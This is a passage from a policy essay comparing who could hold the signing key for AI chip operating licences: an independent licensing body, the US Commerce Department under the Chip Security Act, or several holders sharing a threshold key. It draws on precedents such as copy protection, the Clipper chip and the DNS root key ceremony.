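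| Feature | Non-profit licensing authority | Competing accredited verifiers | Self-regulatory body under a public supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No shareholders, but founding companies may control the votes | Private investors; accreditation can exclude vendors and chip buyers | No shareholders; chip companies are members |
| Source of funds | Standard fees from all vendors, set to cover costs | Fees from the owner under inspection, unless a common fund pays | Compulsory fees from members |
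| Appointment and dismissal | Founders or a charter choose the board | Each firm's investors choose its managers; the accreditor can drop the firm | Members and outsiders share the board; the supervisor can remove directors |
| Access to data | Contracts with every vendor | A contract with each customer, which may be narrow | Membership rules with legal backing |
| Legal duties | Mostly contractual | Contracts and accreditation rules | Statute and rules that the supervisor reviews |
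| Right of appeal | Outside arbitrator | The accreditor | Internal council, then supervisor, then court |

The self-regulatory body does best on duties and appeals, but it would do little for a foreign buyer who distrusts Washington, because a US agency would make the final decisions. A licensing authority could start sooner, since it needs only contracts. It could hire accredited firms to do the measuring but make the licensing decisions itself, so those decisions wouldn't be left to firms that compete for the owner's business.

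### Who has proposed one for AI chips

There are few explicit proposals for an independent body. None of the main designs for operating licences includes a detailed account of how such a body would sign them, though O'Gara and colleagues use the neutral term "license provider", which could include one.

An independent register of chips has more support. An essay in Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, proposes recording the owner of every advanced chip and updating the record at each sale. Fewer than two dozen factories can make such chips, so the register could start from the serial numbers they already assign. The author considers a government agency the most plausible operator but also suggests an industry association or an independent watchdog. Developers would probably report large training runs to the same organisation in advance.

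One informal proposal would have an international non-profit run the register of chip owners. Buyer and seller would both confirm each transfer, and cloud companies would report who was renting their chips. To encourage honest records, the manufacturer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price. The non-profit would return it in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip at the time. For a $40,000 chip, each instalment would be $400. An unclaimed instalment would suggest that the chip had gone missing. The register would show whom to ask about a chip, but it could not stop the chip from running.

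In the US Congress, the idea of chip licences has gone further than that of an independent licensor. In his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), Representative Bill Foster proposed time-limited licences and international cooperation on GPU licensing, but the published summary does not specify who would issue the licences. The Chip Security Act, which deals with chip location, would leave the checking to companies. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents it as an advantage that companies would run the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

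### Theft, delay and political pressure

A new key-holder gives attackers another target. The worst case happened to HDCP in 2010, when somebody published the master key from which its device keys derive. Anyone could then generate valid new keys, so revoking old ones became pointless. An AI chip governor could avoid such a leak by never holding the chips' secret device keys, since it needs only the matching public keys to check attestations. It would still have to protect its own signing key, though the vendor's firmware key would be at least as valuable to a thief.

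The body would also have no police or customs officers, so its power would depend on someone else making vendors build chips that require its signature. Manufacturers accept copy protection because studios insist on it and manufacturers want players that can show films. AACS LA can also buy products in shops, have an independent expert examine them, and sue a manufacturer that has broken the rules. BIS could take the studios' role by granting easier export terms to chips that require the body's signature. Without such terms, a vendor that disliked the body's decisions could leave the licence check out of its next chip.

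Careful procedures take time. After someone published an AACS player's keys in 2007, discs that blocked them took about three months to reach shops. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes the delay partly to the licensing agreement with player manufacturers. Disputes under today's contracts could still be slow. A disputed HDCP revocation lasts about four months if each step takes as long as the contract allows and the arbitrator meets the one-month target. An AACS case lasts about two and a half months before discs with the new block can go on sale. HDCP allows a faster route through the courts when waiting would cause serious and imminent harm.

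Delay affects an expiring licence differently. A television works until somebody proves that its keys should be revoked, whereas an AI chip with a thirty-day licence stops unless the governor renews it. During a four-month appeal, the governor would have to either keep renewing the licence, which gives a smuggler four more months of use, or let the chips stop, which could ruin an honest owner. The governor could reduce the problem by renewing only if the owner let an inspector see the chips within a few days, which a smuggler who had already shipped them to China could not do.

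Mistakes would be expensive too. If Digital Content Protection wrongly revokes a television's keys, the contract limits compensation to $25 per device in some cases, and to one year's fee, or $15,000, in total. That total is less than the price of one H100 at the top of Asterisk's range. A body governing AI chips would need insurance or a large reserve to compensate owners meaningfully, and a few bad decisions could bankrupt it.

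An independent governor's ordinary costs look manageable. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for landmark servers works out at $25 to $125 a year for each of 100,000 chips, though salaries and insurance would add to this. The bigger worry is that the governor might close. Digital Content Protection can end its contracts on six months' notice if it decides the business no longer makes commercial sense. Televisions already in people's homes would keep working, because their keys do not expire, but AI chips on thirty-day licences would stop working if their governor closed. Like a small vendor, the governor would need a successor with access to the key and enough money set aside for the handover. Its charter should also restrict who the successor can be. Digital Content Protection may transfer its contracts to anyone who takes on its obligations, and a similar clause would let an independent governor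 hand its key to a vendor.

Political pressure is the hardest objection to answer. Both copy-protection contracts provide for revoking keys on the orders of the US National Security Agency, a court or another competent authority, and AACS LA has no duty to consult the manufacturer concerned about such an order. A governor based in the United States would probably face similar orders, however independent its board, so the Gulf cloud company would still be exposed to a decision made in Washington. The governor could promise to publish how many orders it received, but a secrecy order might prevent that. It could move to Switzerland, but Nvidia would still be subject to American law when signing the firmware. An international body might spread the pressure among several governments, but those governments would have to agree before it could start work.

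## The case for a government regulator

A government regulator already has powers that an independent body would have to be given. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inspect, investigate and penalise companies, and it can use intelligence that a private organisation may never see. It also decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that US law lets the Commerce Department allow or block these exports without consulting Congress.

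The case also rests on principle, because stopping a company's chips is much like seizing its property. In a democracy, whoever does that normally needs a law that permits it, has to let the owner object, and answers to the public for the result. A vendor's authority comes from a sales contract that the vendor probably wrote. Voters can dismiss a government but not Nvidia's board, and a legislature can question government officials, cut their budget or change the law.

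### How far export law already reaches

Export controls used to apply mainly to sales and shipments, but they now also cover some uses of installed chips. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, the operator of an overseas data centre may need a licence before it uses chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. This is legally close to an operating licence, but the chips will run whether or not the operator has one.

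BIS has also made one type of export authorisation depend on location checks. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants for "National Validated End User" status must be able to verify that their chips have stayed in the intended country, and timed exchanges with landmark servers are one possible method.

A government can also track chips in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. These trackers work while the chips are crated and cannot respond to a landmark server. A vendor that secretly tracked its customers' deliveries would be in trouble if the customers found out.

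Export law is a poor model for due process, though. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. That exemption is easier to defend when the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses a sale, because the buyer keeps its money and can shop elsewhere. When a regulator disables chips, the owner has already paid for them and may have customers waiting.

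Foreign owners would have even less protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, so a Malaysian cloud company with no American presence might struggle to bring a constitutional claim. If Congress made BIS the governor, the statute would need to include safeguards, such as requiring BIS to give reasons for refusals and allowing appeals to an outside body.

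### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to becoming law deals only with the location of chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a bipartisan group backing a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

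On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, so the Act was not yet law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so attaching a small measure to one is a reliable route into law, but the measure gets little scrutiny. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises this route for inhibiting debate.

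Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, but her sources said the bills had changed very little. The best guide to that text is therefore a draft from 28 June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

This draft would mainly require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export to a foreign country or transfer within one. The draft doesn't specify which companies must provide the mechanism, and Commerce would ask for public comments on that before finishing the rules. The draft doesn't require Commerce to cover chips inside the United States, or factories that only make chips to other companies' designs. But Commerce could demand information from almost anyone else who handles an exported chip, including distributors and the people who guard it.

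Four kinds of mechanism would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic assurances that no chips are missing, from a US-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable, provided that American control over the chips is continuous and secure
- timed exchanges with a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show, with significant confidence, that the chips have not gone to a forbidden destination.

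Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept Microsoft's assurances about a data centre it runs in Norway, but require timed exchanges from a new cloud company in Malaysia.

Audits are the easiest of these to fool if the owner knows when they will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could move incriminating equipment before the auditor came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection seems right, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that a smuggler could also bring in fake equipment for the auditor to see. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice visits in its rules. Video inspections would cost less, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage one or generate the video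 with AI. They suggest using timed exchanges as the first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

The Act would make location checks a legal duty. The draft requires the landmark server to be "trusted" but does not name an operator, so Nvidia, BIS or an independent body could run it.

### Who gets the data

The June draft allows, but does not require, Commerce to record the location and current user of every covered chip and to verify both in whatever way it considers appropriate. If Commerce keeps no such record, the data could stay with vendors and exporters, and officials would see only what they asked for.

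The bill's duty to report problems has become weaker since it was introduced. The May 2025 text, published by the House Select Committee on China, would have required Commerce to make export licence holders promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. Under the June 2026 draft, the final rule only "may include" a reporting requirement. If Commerce did include one, it could be stricter in one respect, because it would apply whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, even if the company had no evidence of smuggling. The company would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also trigger the requirement.

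The timetable is also slower. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification. If the new version became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue final rules by the end of the year. It would then have until the end of 2028 to assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and could take up to two more years to require them.

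Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get thirty days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. These conditions are demanding, but an administration that wanted to drop the requirements would itself judge whether they were met.

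### Which method costs least

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of ways to locate chips, written by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduces their work. CSET found that timed exchanges were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's account of an MIT Technology Review article. The MIT Technology Review article also describes them as the hardest to evade.

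Other estimates suggest why CSET reached this result. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for Congress, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the average pay and benefits of an additional BIS employee at $240,000 a year. At that rate, the annual cost that Avellar and Grunewald expect for landmark servers would cover between ten and fifty-two employees. Ten people could visit only a small share of the world's data centres in a year, whereas the servers could check every connected chip every day.

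### From locating chips to stopping them

The Chip Security Act would help BIS find a diverted chip but give it no new way to turn the chip off. The June draft says that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a "kill switch", or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need hardware changes. The draft does not ban such requirements, since it preserves whatever other powers Commerce has. But a company challenging a mandatory off-switch could argue that Congress considered requiring one and chose not to.

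Industry resistance explains some of this caution. Earlier proposals for kill switches and geographical locks stalled or became much weaker after companies objected to the cost, the risk of failures and the effect on foreign sales, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

Foster wants to go further and require licences to operate advanced processors. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that he will propose this next year, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* similarly describes a valid licence as a condition for running the chip. Neither report names the body that would issue the licences. The bill would be very different depending on whether Foster gave that job to BIS or let BIS set the rules while vendors signed the licences.

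### Whether BIS could do the work

CBO expects the Chip Security Act to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, at a total cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, find exporters without licences and write reports for Congress. CBO does not mention running landmark servers, so it seems to assume that companies will do the measuring. If BIS ran the servers itself, the annual cost would roughly double, even using the low estimate for the servers.

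Ten extra people would be a small addition given the scale of chip smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Act, argues that the agency cannot keep up with diversion on this scale unless technology enables companies to report it. CBO expects the Act to expose very few additional people and companies to penalties.

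These numbers are a reason not to have BIS do everything itself, but they are less of a problem if a vendor or contractor runs the servers and reports failures to BIS, which then decides which ones to investigate. BIS would still need a few engineers who could tell whether the contractor was measuring properly. At the salaries CBO assumes, it would be hard to compete with Nvidia for them.

Operating licences would be harder for BIS to run, because it would have to issue renewals every day and it depends on Congress for money. Much of the federal government closes when Congress fails to pass a budget, and the shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. If BIS had issued no renewals during that time, every chip on a thirty-day licence would have stopped, even if licences were normally renewed ten days before they expired.

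Congress could avoid this by classing renewals as essential work, paying for them from a permanent fund, or letting existing licences renew automatically during a shutdown. Automatic renewal would also benefit smugglers, but only if BIS had approved their chips before the shutdown.

### The government's own interests

A government doesn't sell AI chips, but it may still want companies to sell them. In August 2025, the Trump administration planned to take 15% of the revenue from some of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China in return for export licences. Approving $1 billion of these sales would bring the government $150 million, more than sixty times what CBO estimates the ten extra BIS employees would cost in a year.

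Such a plan fails the test of independence, which is that a governor should earn the same whether it approves or refuses an application. The money would presumably go to the Treasury, so the BIS official who reviewed an application would gain nothing personally, but the official's superiors might care a great deal about the revenue. The law is also an obstacle, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export law forbids fees for licence applications. A court or a future Congress could enforce these rules, but they did not prevent the plan.

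The administration later also changed its policy on the chips themselves, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, one generation behind Blackwell, to Chinese customers case by case. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train advanced AI in the short term without achieving their apparent purpose of keeping China using American designs. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips.

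An elected government needs to be able to change its policies to be meaningfully accountable, but with operating licences, a change would also affect chips that customers already own. When BIS tightens its export rules, a cloud company in the Gulf may lose its next delivery, but if BIS also held the governance key, the company could lose the use of its existing data centre within a month.

Some of the evidence of political influence is unproven allegations. Since 2024 the Commerce Department has been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, diverted chips to China. The Justice Department now leads the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Infobae relays a New York Times report that the case moved after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The contact may not have caused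 the move, since a case can also go to prosecutors because it has become more serious. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

The White House's role in legislation is better documented. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, and Congress dropped the measure from that year's defence bill. But the government has not always taken Nvidia's side. President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips out of China, and in November the Commerce Department announced Southeast Asian restrictions that Nvidia had warned in July could materially affect its business.

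Congress may soon have a stronger check on these decisions. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months. The version introduced in the House would also require Commerce to notify Congress thirty days before approving certain licences, which Congress could stop with a joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

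### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried to hold the keys to private hardware before. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but allow investigators to decrypt them. The National Security Agency designed the encryption method and kept it secret.

Each Clipper chip had a unique key, split into two parts that were useless on their own. NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, held one part, and an office of the Treasury Department held the other. This arrangement was called key escrow.

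The phones agreed on a temporary key for each call. The chip encrypted this key with its own unique key and sent the result, along with its identity number, in a short block of data at the start of the call. Investigators with legal authority to listen could read the identity number and ask both agencies for their parts of the unique key. They could then combine the parts to recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

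Using the Clipper chip was voluntary, and customers had little reason to choose it. They could get other encryption, some of it free, that no government had a key to. The chip's design was secret, so outside experts could not properly examine it. The administration offered easier export approval for Clipper products, but foreign customers were the least likely to want a phone that the US government could listen to. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law.

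It also had a serious flaw. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace the block of data with a false one that the other phone would still accept. The check on the block was only 16 bits long, so a forger needed about 65,000 guesses on average. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators could not recover its key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, incorrectly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the back door.

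The comparison with AI chips is only partly fair. Clipper's keys would have opened private conversations, whereas an operating licence or a location check need not reveal anything about a customer's data. Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternatives. Someone who disliked Clipper could use free encryption software instead, but Transformer reported in September 2025 that Chinese competitors such as Huawei were still far behind American vendors in quality and scale. The Chip Security Act would make the checks compulsory for exports, so a foreign customer could not get the same American chip without them.

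The comparison with Clipper is stronger for foreign buyers' distrust, which could lead to lost sales as the alternatives improve. Blaze's attack also closely resembles an owner disabling the licence check and continuing to use the chip. Clipper's keys were divided between two agencies, which protected against a thief or a corrupt official in one of them. This would have done little to reassure a foreign buyer, because both agencies answered to the same president and the government could still have obtained both parts.

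## The case for dividing the key among several holders

A vendor could use the governance key to protect its sales, a government could use it in a trade dispute, and a thief who stole it from an independent body could use it for anything. Each of these abuses would be harder if several holders had to act together. The holders should be unlikely to fail at the same time or for the same reason, unlike the two agencies that held the Clipper chip's keys, which answered to the same president.

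### How a threshold signature works

A threshold signature requires a set number of key-holders, such as three of five, to take part in signing. Usually, a computer picks a curve of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*<sup>2</sup>, where *a* is the private key and *b* and *c* are random, and gives each holder one point on it. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore the key, but two points are compatible with every possible key. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, because two points on an ordinary curve could reveal a little about the key.) The computer that picks the curve briefly holds the whole key. Holders who distrust each other's computers can avoid this by each contributing part of the curve.

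Each holder uses a point to compute part of a signature, so the holders never have to put their points together. Software combines three of the parts into one signature, which the chip checks against a single public key. Alternatively, the chip could store five public keys and count the valid signatures. This takes more memory, but it shows which holders approved, so a holder who helped license a smuggler's chips could be asked to explain. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate proposal for hardware that enforces rules on AI systems, compares this counting to a parliamentary majority.

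Under a three-of-five rule, no single holder has a veto. If one refuses to sign, the other four can still provide the three signatures needed, and it takes three refusals to block a decision. A five-of-five rule gives every holder a veto. In general, with *n* holders and a threshold of *k*, it takes *k* holders to approve a decision and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it.

### Wrongful approval and deadlock

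Suppose that over some period each of five holders has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, and that one holder's corruption makes the others' no more likely. A single holder of the whole key would then fail 10% of the time. For a three-of-five key to fail, at least three holders must be corrupt:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.0081, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five
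- exactly four: 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001.

The total is about 0.86%, roughly a twelfth of the risk with one holder. If each holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable, because of illness, a cyberattack or a lost share, the chance that at least three are unavailable is the same 0.86%. Other thresholds reduce one risk and increase the other.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to approve wrongly | Chance that enough holders are unavailable to block |
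|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% figure is an illustration, but the pattern holds for other small percentages. Requiring all five signatures makes wrongful approval almost impossible, but it also lets one absent holder block every approval.

The table slightly understates the risk of deadlock at higher thresholds, because it leaves out corrupt holders who refuse to sign. If each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable, a given holder could fail to sign a legitimate request up to 19% of the time. A three-of-five key could then deadlock about 5% of the time. Short deadlocks would do no harm if owners renewed their licences early enough, so the holders would mainly have to worry about long ones.

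The calculation also assumes that the holders fail independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an event that compromises all five at once. For example, they might all use the same flawed model of hardware security module (the tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it), or they might all be American companies that receive a secret government order. The risk of wrongful approval under three-of-five would rise from 0.86% to about 2.8%, and even a five-of-five rule could not bring it below 2%. Once the threshold is reasonably high, it would be better to have holders with different suppliers and in different countries than to require another signature.

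### The internet's root key

A quorum of outsiders has helped to protect a key for the internet's address system since 2010. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for domains such as .com, .org and those of each country. Anyone able to forge this list could send users to fake websites. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, prevents this with a chain of signatures. As ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains, a key signing key (KSK) signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone.

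The KSK belongs to a branch of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone, manages the second key. A month or two before each signing ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it will need for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN staff run the ceremony while auditors and other witnesses watch.

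The staff also need at least three of seven Crypto Officers, outside experts who activate the hardware that holds the KSK. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the officers come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or Verisign. Their smart cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and each box takes two physical keys to open. Once the hardware is running, the people in the room check that nobody has altered the file by comparing a short fingerprint of it with the one Verisign supplied, and then sign.

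Anyone can check afterwards what happened at a root KSK ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script and an annotated copy, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and the signing computer's operating system for the ceremony held on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California. The operator of chip governance keys could publish similar records, though it might have to leave out customers' names.

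The ceremony is a less useful model for deciding who may use a chip. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), the staff who manage the root zone check change requests outside the ceremony. The Crypto Officers only confirm that the right keys are in the file, which people with very different politics can do together because they don't have to decide who should run a country's domain. The holders of a chip key, by contrast, would have to agree on which buyers to trust.

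The key holders would also have to sign much more often. A quorum that meets four times a year could not approve 3,300 licences a day. It could instead copy the DNS arrangement and sign a second key each quarter, which an ordinary regulator would use to sign the daily licences. The regulator would govern the chips in practice, but the quorum could replace it at the next ceremony, so a bad regulator would have about three months to do damage.

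### Drilling the boxes

The Crypto Officers do not have a true veto. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers what staff should do if too few officers can attend before the current signatures expire. Staff can reschedule, or ask officers to send their physical keys in tamper-evident packaging. If there is no time for either, they film themselves drilling open the safe deposit boxes. If both sites are inaccessible, they can generate a temporary key elsewhere and publish it.

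ICANN's procedure lets staff drill open a holder's box, which makes sense for the DNS because almost everyone wants the signatures to continue. It also lets them sign extra material in advance when they expect a long disruption, much as a chip owner might renew a licence early. ICANN needed such plans during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had to switch to remote-only attendance for a time. But a government would not regard its share of a chip key as a veto if another government could drill open the box. Rival states would need to keep their shares in their own territory, on equipment they control.

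The root key also shows how separate holders can depend on one supplier. ICANN generated a new KSK in 2023 but had to retire it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware security modules, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes. The seven officers came from seven organisations but could not prevent this, since they all relied on the same equipment. ICANN bought modules from another vendor, generated a replacement key in 2024, and scheduled the final switch to it for 11 October 2026, more than two years later.

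In 2008 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on signing the root zone (Federal Register, 2008). Verisign had proposed a more thorough division, in which several organisations would share control of the KSK, according to the Internet Governance Project. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from the time, shows how this might work. Each organisation would hold a fragment of the key, and some number of them would have to combine their fragments to use it. ICANN ended up operating the key alone with outside officers, so the ceremony's good record doesn't show whether rival organisations would manage to share one.

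### Who sets the rules in the flexHEG proposals

The most detailed plans for joint control of AI chips are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. It could certify what the chip had done, or block computations that broke a set of rules.

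In the first version, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the second processor accept new firmware only if *k* of *n* authorised parties signed it. Chips would stop working unless they were updated regularly, perhaps every three months. To keep the parties from imposing ever harsher rules through updates, an owner could always return to a permanently approved baseline, which might limit only how many chips can work together.

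The 2025 version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, lets a wider range of parties set the rules. The chip's owner could bind the chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel it. An AI company might do this to prove that it was keeping a promise about the size of its models. A single government could require operating licences, or a quorum of states could set the rules.

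A companion volume, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests a basic arrangement for states in which a small group of approvers, probably major powers or blocs, would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after a period such as three months unless a majority of approvers extended it. Changing the rules would therefore be harder than keeping the chips running under the existing ones.

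Requiring unanimous approval should prevent one government from using the rules against another. But it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether the group acts on it, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them won't be worried at all. Smaller states could share a single seat, which would give them some influence without adding many vetoes.

A majority or supermajority vote would be quicker, but a winning coalition could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. The paper therefore predicts that major states will insist on a veto, or on enough votes to amount to one. It gives that number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of three, a state with two votes could not block a decision backed by the other three.

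If every holder must approve an update, one of them could delay an urgent security patch. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would allow different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update, so a patch might need only three of five. The approvers would then need a reliable way to tell a patch from a rule change, because both arrive as new firmware, and an update can also change how the chip accepts future updates.

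### Dividing the power to license

For operating licences, *International Security Applications* suggests almost the opposite threshold. A signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if they all refused. This would protect a cloud company in the Gulf from a dispute with Washington if another state would still sign. But it would not prevent diversion if that state would also sign for smuggled chips. In the table above, a one-of-five key approves wrongly 41% of the time.

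For his hardware off-switch, Petrie again suggests requiring several parties to sign, to guard against key theft. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key could not license every chip. He leaves open who the parties should be, though he mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement.

Petrie also warns that if somebody destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would be permanently disabled. With a three-of-five key, permanently losing any three shares would have the same effect unless there were backups. ICANN could recover from a similar loss by publishing a new root key, but Petrie's hardware has the governor's public key built in. The holders would therefore need backups in several places, and each backup could be stolen.

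*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) also raises the question of custody. It presents a mathematical model in which the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it may run by contributing a special currency for or against it. The model adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total, so broad support counts for more than wealth. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 scores 36. If the supporters win by enough, a signed licence lets the agent use a certain amount of computing power.

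However, the vote has no effect unless somebody signs the licence. Chandra and colleagues say that whoever holds the signing key "is the governance authority", and list a threshold of stakeholder representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent as possible holders. This seems right, and it applies to states as well. A treaty might give ten countries a vote on AI chips, but if one country's agency held the whole key, the other nine would depend on it to respect the result.

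### What the United States and China would need

A key shared with China could not enforce American export controls, because the Chinese government would have to help keep chips from its own companies. The United States could share an export-control key with allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, which would reassure some buyers, though those allies may face the same political pressures. A key shared with China could instead enforce limits that both countries had accepted, for example on the largest training runs.

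The agreement would have to cover Chinese chips as well as American ones. Otherwise, China would gain some control over Nvidia's chips while the United States gained none over Huawei's. Each side would also want to know that the other had not built in a secret way around the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how they might check this. Experts from each side would review the other's designs and source code, and take apart a sample of finished chips to see whether they matched the designs. An international body would monitor the factories and keep a register of powerful chips.

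A government might also secretly license chips that it claims to have lost, and run them in a hidden data centre. *International Security Applications* suggests refusing operating licences to missing chips in a way that other states can verify. But *Technical Options* points out that it is much easier to prove that somebody signed something than that nobody did. Proving that nobody signed would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key.

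### When the members fall out

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union are the approvers, their rules expire every three months, and talks on the next version fail. What happens to the chips then depends on what the three agreed beforehand.

If there is no fallback, all the chips covered by the agreement lock when the rules expire. Any approver could therefore threaten to refuse to sign unless it won concessions. The threat would be especially effective from a state that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, because it could keep computing while its rivals' data centres stopped.

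If any one approver can extend the old rules, no approver can threaten to block an extension until the others give in. But a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension that keeps some of its own data centres under the old ones. Requiring two of the three approvers to sign makes this harder, but two could then together refuse to extend until the third gave in. The paper notes that some people might welcome such pressure, for example if the two wanted stricter safety rules or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

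Expired chips could also fall back to a baseline that allows ordinary work but blocks the development of advanced AI, so hospitals and banks could keep their services running during a dispute. This looks like the best option, but according to the paper it would be very difficult to build into early versions. Major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

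*International Security Applications* uses a simple model to ask whether two rivals would stay in such an agreement. Staying is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that harms both. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement would otherwise win, then breaking it does not pay as long as

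*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

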